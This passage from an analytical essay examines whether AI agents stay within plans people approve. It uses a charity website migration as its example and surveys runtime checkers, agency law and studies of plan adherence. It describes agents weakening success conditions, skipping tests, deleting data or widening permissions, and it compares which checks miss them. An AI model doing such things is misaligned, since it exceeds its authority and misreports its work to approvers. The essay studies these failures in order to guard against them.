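The duty to finish also has to give way to the limits. If the test fails at 10 p.m. on Saturday and the repair will take until Monday, every sequence that still meets the deadline lacks a successful test. An agent that put the deadline first would switch to a broken site. The duty should therefore be to finish in an allowed way or, if none remains, to tell the approver.

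Allowing every beginning also lets the agent stop anywhere. The approver may be content if it stops before copying anything, but much less so if it stops just afterwards and leaves donors' details on a server nobody uses. She could add a duty to delete that copy if the move falls through. Zhu and Wang call such duties obligations. A new subgoal cannot remove an obligation, and the task does not count as complete until the agent has met each one. Zhu and Wang don't guarantee that the agent will find a workable plan or finish the task, but they show that if the task closes under their rules, its required final conditions hold.

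### Some way that works and every way the agent might choose

When the agent proposes "copy the donor records", it suggests that this can be done. The approver may take it to mean that any way the agent does it will be fine. Work on high-level actions shows how much these two claims differ.

A high-level action is one an agent can carry out in several more detailed ways. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions at the level of reading a word or striking a key. Nobody can plan that far ahead in keystrokes, so a planner has to reason with larger actions, such as typing a paragraph or giving a conference talk. Ideally, the planner could tell whether a plan made of these actions would work before deciding how to carry out any of them.

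Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Wolfe proposed a way to do this in 2007. They describe a high-level action by the set of states that an agent could reach through some way of carrying it out. "Copy the donor records" might lead to three:

- **Direct transfer:** the new host has the records.
- **Download by hand:** the new host has them, and so does the charity's own computer.
- **Outside service:** the new host has them, and so does another company.

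The planner then works out which states testing could lead to from each of these, and does the same for each later step in the plan. If at least one final state meets the goal, the plan can succeed. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe call this an "angelic" semantics because the planner can assume the gaps in the plan will be filled in its favor, since it will fill them itself later.

Suppose the agent has these three ways to copy the records, two ways to test the site and four possible hours for the switch, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 ways to fill in the plan. The agent can truthfully claim that the plan can work if at least one of them works. If the approver objects to the outside service, 8 of the 24 are unacceptable to her, but the agent's claim is still true. She needs all 24 to be acceptable because the agent will choose among them.

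An angelic choice would not harm her if the agent cared about the same things she does. But an agent that weighs price and speed but not donors' privacy will choose the free service, which is a good choice by its own criteria. Grosz and Kraus's condition for sharing a plan does not rule this out, because it requires only a shared belief that some method exists.

The same approach can also answer the approver's question. Working out exactly which states an action can lead to is often too hard, so Marthi, Russell and Wolfe use two approximations. The lower one contains only states that the agent can definitely reach, and the upper one contains every state it might reach, perhaps along with some it can't. If the lower set contains a goal state, the agent has at least one way of carrying out the action that reaches the goal. If every state in the upper set is acceptable, every way of carrying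 out the action leads to an acceptable state. The upper set can cause false alarms because it may contain bad states that the agent can't reach.

Goldman objected that looking only at successful plans leaves out what happens when an agent carries one out. The agent makes the choices during planning, but the environment determines some of them during execution, and a careful designer should assume that the results may be bad. He also noted that even during planning, the steps for one goal can interfere with those for another. He wanted designers to be able to state properties that hold for any plan containing a given method, a ready-made procedure for carrying out a task.

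In one of his examples, a satellite has to send data to the ground. The method points the antenna at the ground station, transmits, and then stops. In between, a "protection" keeps the planner from inserting any step that would turn the antenna, whatever else the satellite has to do. The approver could also use a protection, such as "Keep the old site running until the new one has passed its test." This would rule out every sub-plan that closes the old account early, including ones she hasn't imagined.

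### Checking an agent's new subgoals

Zhu and Wang built a program that applies the containment test while an agent works. It starts from a structured contract that a person has approved. The contract lists the sequences of actions the agent may take, the states it must never bring about, the resources it may use, its obligations and the conditions for finishing. The agent must submit a formal description whenever it wants to add a subgoal, replace one or hand one to another agent, and a separate checker decides whether to allow the change. The agent's explanation of why the subgoal is a good idea does not affect the decision.

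The central condition is

*new* ⊆ *parent* ∩ *remaining*

where ∩ means "belonging to both". *New* is the set of action sequences that the proposed subgoal could lead to. *Parent* is the set that the goal above it still allows. *Remaining* is what the contract still allows after everything the agent has done so far.

The charity's £200 cap shows why the set of remaining permitted sequences has to be updated as the agent acts. On Monday the approved set includes sequences in which the agent buys the £60 migration tool. Once it has bought the £150 server, none of those remain, so it can't add the tool when it replans on Wednesday. Zhu and Wang check a replacement subgoal against what remains of the approved set, so an agent can change its method but can't recover a budget it has already spent.

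Their main example is an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment. It may select a version of the software that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and direct the public's traffic to the selected version. Each action is allowed on its own. The contract forbids sending traffic to an unreviewed version, so the order matters:

| Sequence | Result |
|---|---|
| Select the unreviewed version, record a review, direct traffic to it | Allowed |
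| Select the unreviewed version, direct traffic to it | Refused |

The last action is the same in both rows, so a check that compares each action with a list of allowed actions must either let the unreviewed version go live or block the reviewed one too. In the refused case, the agent had also replaced its success condition with an easier one, that the live system responds. Zhu and Wang's checker rejects that change of goal before the agent directs any traffic. An agent that redefined step four of the charity's plan as "get the new site online" and dropped the test would fail in the same way.

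They tested the checker on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, an agent with the same contract and the same tools either kept to the task or drifted from it. The checker let all 48 proper cases finish, and none of the drifted ones reached a forbidden state. It refused 43 of the drifted cases outright and suspended the other 5 until the agent obtained fresh authorization, because the rules or circumstances had changed since the last check. Zhu and Wang compared it with simpler checks, which also let all 48 proper cases finish:

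| Check | Drifted cases let through | Caught only afterwards | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed actions | 44 | 0 | 33 |
| Inspection of the final state | 11 | 33 | 33 |
| Whole sequence of actions, past and planned | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's full check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check in the third row is the closest to the bare idea of a set of permitted executions. In five of the 11 cases it missed, the agent widened the resources it could use. In another five it relied on out-of-date authorization, and in one it combined subgoals without the required evidence. None of these problems showed up in the check's description of the action sequence. If an agent uses the same tool to repair one customer's account and then every customer's, the two repairs look the same in a description that names only the tool. Sequences can capture such differences only if the description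 includes them.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu and Wang designed the cases themselves, though they borrowed the outlines of half the task templates from public benchmarks. They also specified by hand what every action does, in a domain with finitely many states. They did not measure how often a real language-model agent proposes bad subgoals, or whether it can describe its subgoals in the required form. The results show that the program enforces its rules on these cases and that simpler checks miss violations of those rules.

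Another difficulty is that when an agent works on several subgoals at once, the checker has to consider every order in which their steps could mix. Two independent sub-plans of five steps each can mix in 252 ways, and three can mix in 756,756. The checker refuses any combination that would require it to examine more than 4,096 orders. Rules about which steps come first reduce the number, and the charity's plan has several.

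Under this approach, an agent can replan at any time within the contract, and the checker doesn't evaluate its reasons. Changing the contract, for example to move the switch to Sunday, requires the person's approval and starts a new execution.

### Adding steps without changing the results

Reading the approved set strictly can restrict the agent too much. If the charity's plan allows only copy, test and switch, the agent isn't even allowed to reset a forgotten password. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, designed for agents that answer requests by calling software tools.

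Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The agent needs seven calls, two to look up the cities' coordinates, two to work out the dates, and three to fetch the forecasts. The system first produces a plan with five actions, consisting of one lookup, one date and three forecasts, because its planner tracks only whether some coordinates are available, not which city they belong to. During execution, a language model detects that the coordinates for Nice are missing and proposes another lookup. It later adds the second date.

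The system's fixed rule allows a refinement to add up to four supporting calls, each of which must help supply something that a pending final action needs. Here, the final actions are the three forecasts the user asked for. A refinement may not add, remove or reorder final actions, and the rest of the plan must still be executable after the additions.

The approved plan permits every sequence that contains the final actions in the planned order, with suitable supporting calls before them. The charity's agent can therefore reset its password. The rule also protects the results the approver asked for, because the agent couldn't quietly drop "tell the staff" if that were a final action.

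But the permitted executions depend on which actions count as final. If the approver lists only a working site and an informed staff as results, copying and testing become supporting steps. The free outside service would then be an acceptable addition, because it supplies records that the new site needs, unless a separate authorization rule blocked it. Worse, the planner looks for the shortest plan, so it would leave out the test unless someone had made testing a requirement for the switch. An approver who cares about the test has to list it as a result or make it a condition of a later step.

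The rule doesn't check whether an addition is necessary either. Shrestha and colleagues note that a pointless second lookup for Paris would pass as easily as the one for Nice. A second purchase of a server would do more harm than a wasted lookup. The restriction on order applies only to refinements. If a call fails, the system may search for a new plan, which can put the final actions in a different order.

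With three language models on four benchmarks, the system did better than a standard tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons, by up to 28.9 points. These tests measured how well agents completed users' requests. No person approved the five-action plan, so we can't tell from the tests whether an approver would have accepted the additions. The rule mainly helps the plan finish, whereas Zhu and Wang's condition keeps it within its limits. An agent working on the charity's website would need both checks.

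### Permissions and the choice of plan

Two plans for the same task can require different permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that could prepare a report either by processing a set of approved records on the user's own system or by retrieving a larger dataset and sending it to an outside analysis service. The assistant needs every permission in the second plan to carry that plan out, but if both reports would be good enough, the user could get hers without granting most of them.

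An approver who sees only one plan can easily mistake what the plan needs for what the task needs. If the charity's agent proposes the outside migration service and asks permission to share donor records with it, sharing them looks unavoidable, even though downloading the records by hand would not require it. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the agent first look for a good enough plan that fits within its existing permissions, and ask for more only if it finds none.

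There may be no single least intrusive plan. Downloading the data by hand puts donors' details on an office computer that volunteers may use, while a direct transfer needs the passwords to both hosts. If none of the adequate plans is clearly the least intrusive, Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the approver several of them and what each would expose. This gives her more to read, but it lets her choose a set of permitted executions before the agent chooses one from it.

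Permissions can also fail to match the approved set when a limit applies to the task as a whole. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two others, each permitted to buy one, and together they buy two. A retry can have the same effect. If the charity's agent orders the £90 server, receives no confirmation and orders again, the charity may pay £180 for two servers. The £200 cap doesn't prevent this, because the total is below it. The plan has to allow only one server, and the agent has to treat the first order as possibly complete until it finds out whether it went through.

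### Who turns the plan into a set

The main objection to this view is that a plan written in ordinary language doesn't specify an exact set of executions. "Switch the web address on Saturday night" may or may not include 12.30 on Sunday morning. "Test it" could mean loading the home page or making a trial donation from three kinds of phone. Each reading permits a different set, and the approver didn't accept either one in particular.

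The plan's omissions cause more trouble than its vague words. On a closed reading, the agent may do only what the plan mentions, so it can't answer the new host's request to verify the account, and the move fails. On an open reading, the agent may do anything the plan doesn't rule out. Automated planners often read partial plans openly, so a sequence can include extra actions as long as it satisfies the plan's constraints. This is convenient when a program is searching for a solution, but it would also let the charity's agent delete the old site on Sunday, since no step forbids it.

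Zhu and Wang leave this problem outside their system. A language model may draft the structured contract, but the contract has no authority until a person or a trusted service approves it, and the checker does not determine whether one sentence in ordinary language follows from another. Shrestha and colleagues let a language model turn requests into goals, and they acknowledge that their system still relies on the model's judgment of whether the user's words express a given goal.

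A defender can reply that the planning theory has the same problem, since an agent checking options for compatibility must also decide whether 12.30 on Sunday morning conflicts with "Saturday night". But if the filter lets through an option it should exclude, the agent only makes some worse decisions, and it can still weigh that option on its merits. On the permitted-executions view, only the boundary of the set separates an authorized action from an unauthorized one, so whoever draws it decides what the approver has agreed to. If the agent draws it, the agent can give itself more freedom by reading the plan broadly.

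The approver can narrow the set of permitted executions without listing them. For example, banning outside companies from keeping donor records removes all eight unacceptable ways of filling in the plan. Limits on money, places and recipients are easy to state exactly, but standards such as "a proper test" are not.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish whether a policy captures what the user permits from whether the system enforces it. They recommend showing the user the limits she is approving and recording the version she approves. If she sees only the five steps while the checker enforces a longer contract, the checker can verify that the agent stayed within the contract, but not that she agreed to it.

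The agent also needs a rule for the remaining doubts. It could keep more than one reading of the plan, go ahead with a refinement that every reasonable reading allows, drop one that every reading forbids, and ask about the rest. Every reading allows changing the address at 11 p.m. on Saturday and forbids changing it on Monday. For 12.30 on Sunday morning, the agent would have to ask or choose an earlier hour. Zhu and Wang's checker handles uncertainty in a similar way, though the uncertainty comes from missing information and limits on computation rather than from the meaning of words. When it can't establish that a step is allowed, it blocks the step.

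## Ten later choices under one approved plan

Suppose the charity's agent makes ten choices after the approver has accepted the five steps and the £200 cap. Each choice is a separate case, and the agent makes it without asking her.

1. It picks a free, widely used program to copy the donor records.
2. Before copying anything, it backs up the records to another folder on the old host. The plan lists no backup.
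3. The rebuild runs late, so it skips the test to meet Saturday.
4. The new site is ready early, so it switches the web address on Friday evening.
5. It buys the £60 migration tool after renting the £150 server.
6. On Sunday it deletes the records on the old host.
7. The new host can't read the old file format, so the agent sends the records through an outside company's conversion service.
8. It finds that one bad setting was slowing the old site, repairs that, and drops the move.
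9. It counts the test as passed once the front page loads.
10. It emails the donors as well as the staff, to tell them that a new company holds their details.

In the table, "yes" means the agent may go ahead on that view. "If better" means it may go ahead if it expects a better result. "If silence is open" means the answer depends on whether the agent may do things the plan doesn't mention. A "no" under the planning theory means the compatibility filter drops the option, though a strong enough reason could still reopen the plan.

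| Choice | Planning theory | Shared intention | Permitted executions | Free replanning | Fact that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| 2. Backup | Yes | Yes | If silence is open | Yes | The plan's wording |
| 3. No test | No | No | No | If better | Whether the agent can undo the switch |
| 4. Friday switch | No | No | No | If better | Who relies on Saturday |
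| 5. Tool and server | No | No | No | No, if the cap limits the whole task | The wording of the cap |
| 6. Deleting old records | Yes | Only after checking her plans | If silence is open | If better | Whether the agent can undo it |
| 7. Conversion service | Yes | Only after checking her plans | Yes, unless the terms limit who receives the records | If better | The plan's wording |
| 8. Repairing the old site | No | No | No | If better | What she asked for |
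| 9. Front-page test | If the agent believes that is enough | If she would accept it as a test | If "test" covers it | If better | The plan's wording |
| 10. Telling the donors | Yes | Only after checking her plans | If silence is open | If better | Her other plans |

The views agree about the copying program because copying the records requires one. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a set of teaching materials on the law of people who act for others, gives a similar example, in which someone who asks a mechanic to repair her brakes doesn't need to authorise the use of a half-inch socket.

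They also agree about the tool, as long as the cap limits what the approver will pay for any version of the move. A free replanner may replace Monday's plan, but it can't spend more of her money by doing so. Because the approver never saw the £150 server, the agent may still cancel it if the host gives refunds. With a full refund, it can rent the £90 server and keep the tool. If the host keeps half the rent, the total is £75 + £90 + £60 = £225, which is over the cap, and the agent has to do without the tool.

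### What a plan's silence leaves open

The backup, the deletion and the email to donors all add something the plan doesn't mention. In a passage reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the nineteenth-century jurist Francis Lieber considers a housekeeper who gives a servant money and tells him to fetch soupmeat. Lieber lists eight things the servant has to work out for himself, such as that the money is for the meat and is not a present, that he should go to the usual butcher, and that he should bring back the change. Lieber argues that if the housekeeper had spelled out all eight, each would have needed further explanation, without end.

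So nobody can follow a strictly closed reading, though some designers come close. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers agents that handle email, calendars and tickets. It lets an agent mark an email as read without permission only if the agent also does something else with that email, such as reply to it or archive it. Every change to a calendar or a ticket needs explicit authorization. By a standard like this, the charity's agent would overstep even with the backup.

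*ContextCov* (2026) gives a reason to interpret unclear instructions strictly. Its system turns the written instructions that programmers leave for coding agents into automatic checks. If the instruction is to use pnpm, a program that installs software packages, the system blocks three rival programs everywhere, though the writer may have meant something narrower. A programmer who notices a wrong block can lift it, whereas missed violations accumulate.

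This argument depends on wrongly blocked actions doing little harm and on someone being there to lift the block, and neither is true of the backup. If a faulty copying program damages the original records while the approver is asleep, the charity may lose them for good without a backup. Shrestha and colleagues' looser rule would not help, because it allows only additions that supply something a later step needs, and no step needs a backup as long as the copying goes well.

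The law of agency offers a middle course. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law quoted in Open Casebook, an agent may do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. An agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

The backup is like the petrol. It protects the records during a step the approver accepted, it stays on a host that already holds them, and the agent can remove it later. If the agent stored the backup with an online storage company instead, it would have to justify sharing the records as well as copying them.

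The deletion does not help complete any of the five steps. Step one is to copy the records, and copying normally leaves the original in place. If the step had been to "move" them, the approver would have much less reason to object. The agent needs access to the old host to copy the records, but that access doesn't settle what else it may do there. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, recommends that users distinguish permission to inspect a report from permission to change the system behind it. This advice is based on the study's findings, but the study did not test whether following it helps.

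Deleting the old records would give thieves one fewer place to look, but the treasurer may still need them for last year's receipts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes rules for judging when an agent has done more than the user asked. Under those rules, telling the user about an extra step and how to reverse it counts in the agent's favour only if the step is reversible. By that standard, the agent could tell the approver about the backup afterwards but should ask her before deleting anything.

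Agents may not recognise when they need to ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), coding agents received incomplete instructions for managing software systems. They asked more questions when the instruction left out more about the target, such as which of several code branches the user meant. They did not respond in the same way when an action could affect more of the system. The paper's explanation is that a wide effect signals danger but leaves no missing fact to ask about. "Delete the records on the old host" has a clear target, so an agent like these might delete them without asking.

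An open reading also relies on the agent to infer what people leave unsaid. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with unstated requirements, such as protecting privacy or avoiding a catastrophe, and the best model passed 48.3%. Newer models may do better, but Lieber's servant also had the advantage of knowing the household. This is a reason to read silence more narrowly for an AI agent than for an experienced employee, at least when the agent can't undo the step.

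The conversion service is harder because somebody has to convert the files before the new host can read them, so it looks like a means and not an extra. According to *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015), a person can agree to the scope of a job someone does for her without knowing everything it may involve. But if she consents to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, her consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act she could reasonably expect, and the agent must tell her the facts that matter.

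The approver agreed to have the records copied, but not to have donors' details given to a company she had never heard of. The software isn't an agent in DeMott's legal sense, which requires a person who agrees to act, but the approver's position is like a principal's in that she can't weigh a risk nobody has told her about. Converting the files on the charity's own computer would avoid the problem.

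### Whose plans a sub-plan has to fit

Telling the donors is consistent with everything the agent plans to do, so the email passes the agent's own filter. But suppose the approver has promised the trustees that they can read her letter to the donors before it goes out. An agent that intends its plans to mesh with hers would check with her first, because it can't take back an email. The agent can't tell from "Tell the staff" in step five whether she left the donors out deliberately or didn't think about them.

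The agent doesn't have to ask about every choice. Nobody else has to plan around which copying program it uses, so that choice is unlikely to disrupt the approver's plans. The email, the deletion and the Friday switch affect people outside the job, so the agent has more reason to ask about them.

The Friday switch shows that someone other than the approver may rely on a step. Suppose the approver has told the staff they can keep adding events to the old site until Saturday afternoon. If the agent switches on Friday, visitors won't see anything the staff add on Saturday. The shared-intention view covers the staff only because she made the arrangement with them. If they had heard about Saturday from a colleague, she might not know anyone was relying on it.

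A defender of free replanning can count the staff's lost work as a reason to wait, since a plan that wastes their work is worse. The two views disagree about what the agent should do when it doesn't know whether anyone is relying on Saturday. A free replanner can act on the information it has, which includes nothing about the staff. On the shared-intention view, the agent has to find out before it moves the switch.

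If nobody is relying on the Saturday date, free replanning gives the right answer. The approver may have chosen Saturday only because she expected the work to take five days, and switching early would then give the agent an extra day to fix problems. But the plan sets the switch for Saturday night, whereas "by Saturday night" would have allowed an earlier one. The agent can see that wording but may not know the reason for it, and it can find out with one message.

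### Whether a good end can replace an approved means

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 763 reports, or 11.5%, described an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan it had established with the user. An agent may have a good reason to do so. Bratman and colleagues describe a case much like repairing the old site. Their robot Rosie sets out to fix a faulty computer display by replacing the picture tube and brings a new tube along. On arrival, Rosie finds that the contrast control is off. Turning it up conflicts with the plan, but it is so much cheaper than replacing the tube that the filter override lets the option through, and Rosie changes its plan.

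The planning theory therefore allows some substitutions of means. But Rosie was asked to fix the display, and the robot itself chose to use a new tube, whereas the charity asked for a move to a new host. If the approver had complained that the site was slow and the agent had suggested the move, repairing the setting might have been what she wanted. As it is, the agent would have to guess why she wants to leave. She may, for example, expect the old host to raise its prices, in which case a faster site there wouldn't help her.

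DeMott distinguishes agents, in the legal sense, from trustees and others who exercise their own judgment in someone's interest. An agent acts as an extension of the principal, who can give new instructions along the way, and should interpret her instructions as she would wish at the time it acts. This gives some support to free replanning, because the approver may want something different on Wednesday from what she accepted on Monday. But she can state her own wishes. According to *AM-Bench*, a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change are different outcomes. The agent can report the bad setting and propose a repair while it continues the move.

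Skipping the test is different because the approver accepted two terms, the test and the Saturday deadline, that the agent can no longer meet together. Defenders of free replanning would have the agent compare the likely results, which depend partly on whether it can undo the switch. If the old site is still running, the agent can point the address back to it, but it may not recover a donation that failed overnight on a broken form. If it can't reach the approver, it does better to leave the old site up and switch after the test. But if the old host is closing the account at midnight, waiting would take the charity's site offline, and switching to an untested site may do less harm. The agent would then depart from the plan because no option fits it, and it should tell the approver so.

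When the agent counts the front page loading as a test, it claims to have followed the plan. The planning theory is of limited help here because it requires sub-plans only as extensive as the agent believes it needs, so an agent that sincerely thinks the front page is enough meets the requirement. Under the Restatement, an agent follows the meaning it knows the principal has in mind or, if it doesn't know, the meaning a reasonable person in its position would understand. A reasonable person would see that this charity takes donations through its site and that the test comes just before the public starts using it, so the test has to include the donation form.

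An agent can therefore use a step's purpose to interpret the step, but not to justify replacing it. An agent that considered the purpose only when doing so saved it work would be interpreting the plan in bad faith.

### A builder's departures from a specification

Builders also work from an agreed description that leaves many details open, and courts have long had to judge their departures from it. Jacob & Youngs built George Kent a country house for more than $77,000. The contract required wrought-iron pipe made in Reading. Because of a subcontractor's oversight, much of the pipe came from other factories, and Kent learned this only after he had moved in. Most of the pipe was inside the walls by then, and replacing it would have meant demolishing large parts of the house. The builder sued for the remaining $3,483.46 of the price.

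The builder won by four judges to three. Cardozo (1921), in *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent*, wrote that Kent was due only the difference in value, which would be nominal or nothing. But he denied that builders have any "general license" to install whatever they judge "just as good". A court has to weigh the purpose of the work, what the owner wanted, the builder's excuse, and how harsh it would be to insist on the exact terms, and a builder who deliberately departs from those terms can't expect leniency.

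Most of the choices that conflict with the plan are deliberate. An agent that switches on Friday, skips the test or drops the move knows what the plan requires and does something else. Buying the tool could be an innocent mistake if the agent believed it cost £40. So the more lenient side of the court would excuse some mistakes but gives little support to free replanning.

McLaughlin, one of the three dissenting judges, would have held the builder to the contract. In his view, Kent was entitled to Reading pipe even if he wanted it on a whim. McLaughlin quoted an older decision saying that a builder hired to put up a plain Doric column may not put up a more costly and elegant Corinthian one instead. On this reasoning, it is no defence that the repaired old site is better than the new one would have been.

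The majority did not think that the change of pipe was within the contract either. When Kent asked for another hearing, the New York Court of Appeals refused in *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), explaining that the law does not cancel the builder's promise but limits the remedy to damages. The court treated whether the builder kept to the agreement as a separate question from what should follow if he didn't. The approver can likewise object that the agent had no authority to make the switch on Friday and still decide to leave the new site up.

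The House of Lords case *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* shows that a departure from a plan can matter even if the result works well. Stephen Forsyth ordered a swimming pool 7 feet 6 inches deep, and the builder made it shallower. According to The Independent, the trial judge found the pool safe for diving. Forsyth didn't get the cost of rebuilding it, which would have been out of all proportion to the benefit, but he kept £2,500 for the loss of enjoyment. Similarly, an approver who had made the look of the pages part of the plan could object to a rebuilt site that takes donations well but looks nothing like the old one.

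The builder cases complicate the point that an agent has reason to ask before taking a step it can't undo. Once the agent has acted, the approver has a harder time getting what she originally agreed to, because the step can't be undone. Cardozo noted this difference between work fixed to the land and goods that the buyer can return. If an agent could always count on this leniency, it would benefit from acting without asking on exactly the steps it should ask about. Refusing leniency for deliberate departures removes that advantage.

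Many of these building disputes are about money and arise after the work is finished, when changing it is expensive. The charity's agent can usually send a message to ask before it acts, so it has less excuse for going ahead on its own than a builder who finds the wrong pipe behind a finished wall.

A later New York case, which the New York Appellate Digest (2022) summarises, helps to judge the size of a change. A concrete subcontract specified pouring and excluded pumping, and the company that had hired the subcontractor later asked for pumping. The court called this a material change but not a "cardinal" one, which would change the contract's main purpose and make it a new undertaking. The hiring company asked for the change, so the decision doesn't let a builder make one alone. But the distinction also applies to the charity's plan. Moving the switch to Friday changes a term and leaves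 the job the same, so the agent can ask the approver to amend Monday's plan. Repairing the old site and dropping the move would be a different job, and the agent would need her approval for a new plan.

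## Whether language-model agents hold to the plans they state

The five steps that the charity's agent shows the approver on Monday work as an intention only if they affect what the agent does later. The planning theory describes three such effects. An intention gives the agent problems to solve, rules out options that conflict with it, and guides the agent until the job is done or there is reason to stop. If the agent intends to test the site, it works out how to test it, turns down a rebuilding schedule that leaves no time for a test, and looks for another way if its first testing tool crashes.

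Researchers can get better evidence of these effects by changing the plan and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Checking whether the agent took the steps it listed isn't enough, because it might have taken them anyway. For example, most web developers test a site before launch, and a model trained on their work might do so with no plan at all.

A language-model agent's stated plan could affect its later actions because the plan stays in the text that the model processes before each step. But the plan soon makes up very little of that text. After 50 tool results of 300 words each, a 100-word plan is less than 1% of it.

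*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older agent designs with eight current software frameworks and 42 specialised systems. In the older belief-desire-intention designs, which turned Bratman's theory into software, an intention persists until a condition for reconsidering it is met. Fan and Lan distinguish systems that only store a record of an intention from systems in which a trigger automatically acts on it. They found modern examples of lasting intentions, of rules for reconsidering them, and of the ability to change the method of reasoning along the way, but no system that combined all three. This finding depends on their classification of the systems, which no second researcher has independently repeated.

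### What happens when researchers change the plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program in which a language model fixes reported bugs in real software projects. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. They ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) under eight settings:

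- the standard plan
- no plan
- the plan without the reproduction phase
- the plan without the validation phase
- the plan with the project's existing tests added at the start and end
- the plan with a summary of changes added
- the plan with the patch before the reproduction test
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps

All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code and patched it without writing tests, and DeepSeek-R1's success fell sharply. This fits the first role of an intention, since the plan gave these models problems to solve that they would otherwise have skipped. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fixed only slightly fewer bugs because they followed much of the standard plan without being given it, so their high compliance with that plan partly reflects habit.

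Plans that went against a model's habits are more informative. When the plan listed every phase except reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests less consistently than they did with no plan. Leaving the phase out seems to have discouraged it, which looks a little like ruling out an option, although neither model dropped the phase altogether. Changing the order had less effect on Devstral-small, which often reproduced the bug first even when told to patch first.

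According to the planning theory, Devstral-small may not have broken any commitment. Its plan came from its instructions, and a plan given to an agent is only a recipe until the agent adopts it. This excuse is weaker for the charity's agent, which wrote its own five steps.

Liu and colleagues also found that a poor plan did more harm than no plan, so the text of a plan must affect later action. But the harm doesn't always come from following the bad plan. With the reproduction phase removed, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, repeated the error and ended its run. The change of wording disrupted the model's tool use, but not because the model was committed to the plan.

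Sometimes agents followed the standard plan too closely. Without the plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with it. After repeated runs to allow for chance, between 4 and 16 such bugs remained per model. In these cases, the plan had led the agent to write a reproduction test, the test was wrong, and the agent kept patching the code to satisfy it. Bratman would count this as an obvious case for reconsidering the plan. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have seen the solution in training.

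Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. It also raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left the others' about the same. This is consistent with a plan losing influence as the text grows. Needing reminders doesn't show that a model lacks intentions, since people need them too. But the result suggests that the software around a model can supply some of the persistence that, according to the planning theory, should come from the agent.

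### Plans that agents write for themselves

An approver usually reads a plan that the agent wrote for the specific task. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested such plans on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified). Three models, Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, each wrote a plan and then worked through the task in an ordinary loop. They could see the plan as they worked, but nothing enforced it.

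A program then matched the declared steps to the actions. It counted a plan's structure as kept only if the agent had carried out every step it could match, in the declared order, with any number of other actions in between. The paper's summary says that 22–45% of runs kept their structure on three of the benchmarks, but its detailed results also include 12% for Gemma on bug fixing. These are the ranges across the three models:

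| Steps in the plan | Household tasks | Mind2Web | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% |
| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4–11% | 0–4% |
| All plans | 22–27% | 28–45% | 12–25% |

Some of the rows for longer plans are based on few runs. The agents did better on WebArena, keeping 42–68% of plans according to the detailed results, though the paper's discussion gives 66–69%.

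The decline with length could occur even if agents were no more likely to depart from a plan at later steps than at earlier ones. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step in order would keep 33% of five-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. From the first row to the second, the figures for Mind2Web and bug fixing fall at about the rate that a constant chance would give. On household tasks, Qwen and Gemma did much worse on plans of six or seven steps than their results on shorter plans would predict, so something beyond the number of steps was probably involved.

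Deciding whether an agent kept to its plan is also hard for people. Two annotators judged the same 100 household runs and agreed on 71, for a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Liu and colleagues got a kappa of 0.99 when two people and their program sorted single actions into the four phases of bug fixing. Identifying an action as a patch is much easier than judging whether a whole run carried out a plan, which is what approvers care about.

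Having a plan made little difference to whether the agents succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 44% of household tasks without a plan and 48% with one, while its success rate at bug fixing fell from 38% to 36%. When another model rated the quality of the plans for household tasks, the ratings were almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded.

Oota and colleagues then built programs that enforce a plan's structure, for example by handing the agent one subgoal at a time. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose one of four planning styles and the matching program ran it, the model completed 72% of the household tasks. Using the single best style for every task, it completed 92%. In that style, the agent writes several plans, tries each from a fresh start and picks the best result. An agent can do this in a simulation, but the charity's agent can't move the donor records three times and keep the best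 attempt.

So the agents did better when other software held them to a plan than when they were only given the plan as text. This gives some support to Bratman and colleagues' decision to store plans separately. But even with enforcement, agents whose plans were divided into subgoals completed every step in only 30–41% of household tasks before reaching the limit on actions.

### When a choice becomes fixed

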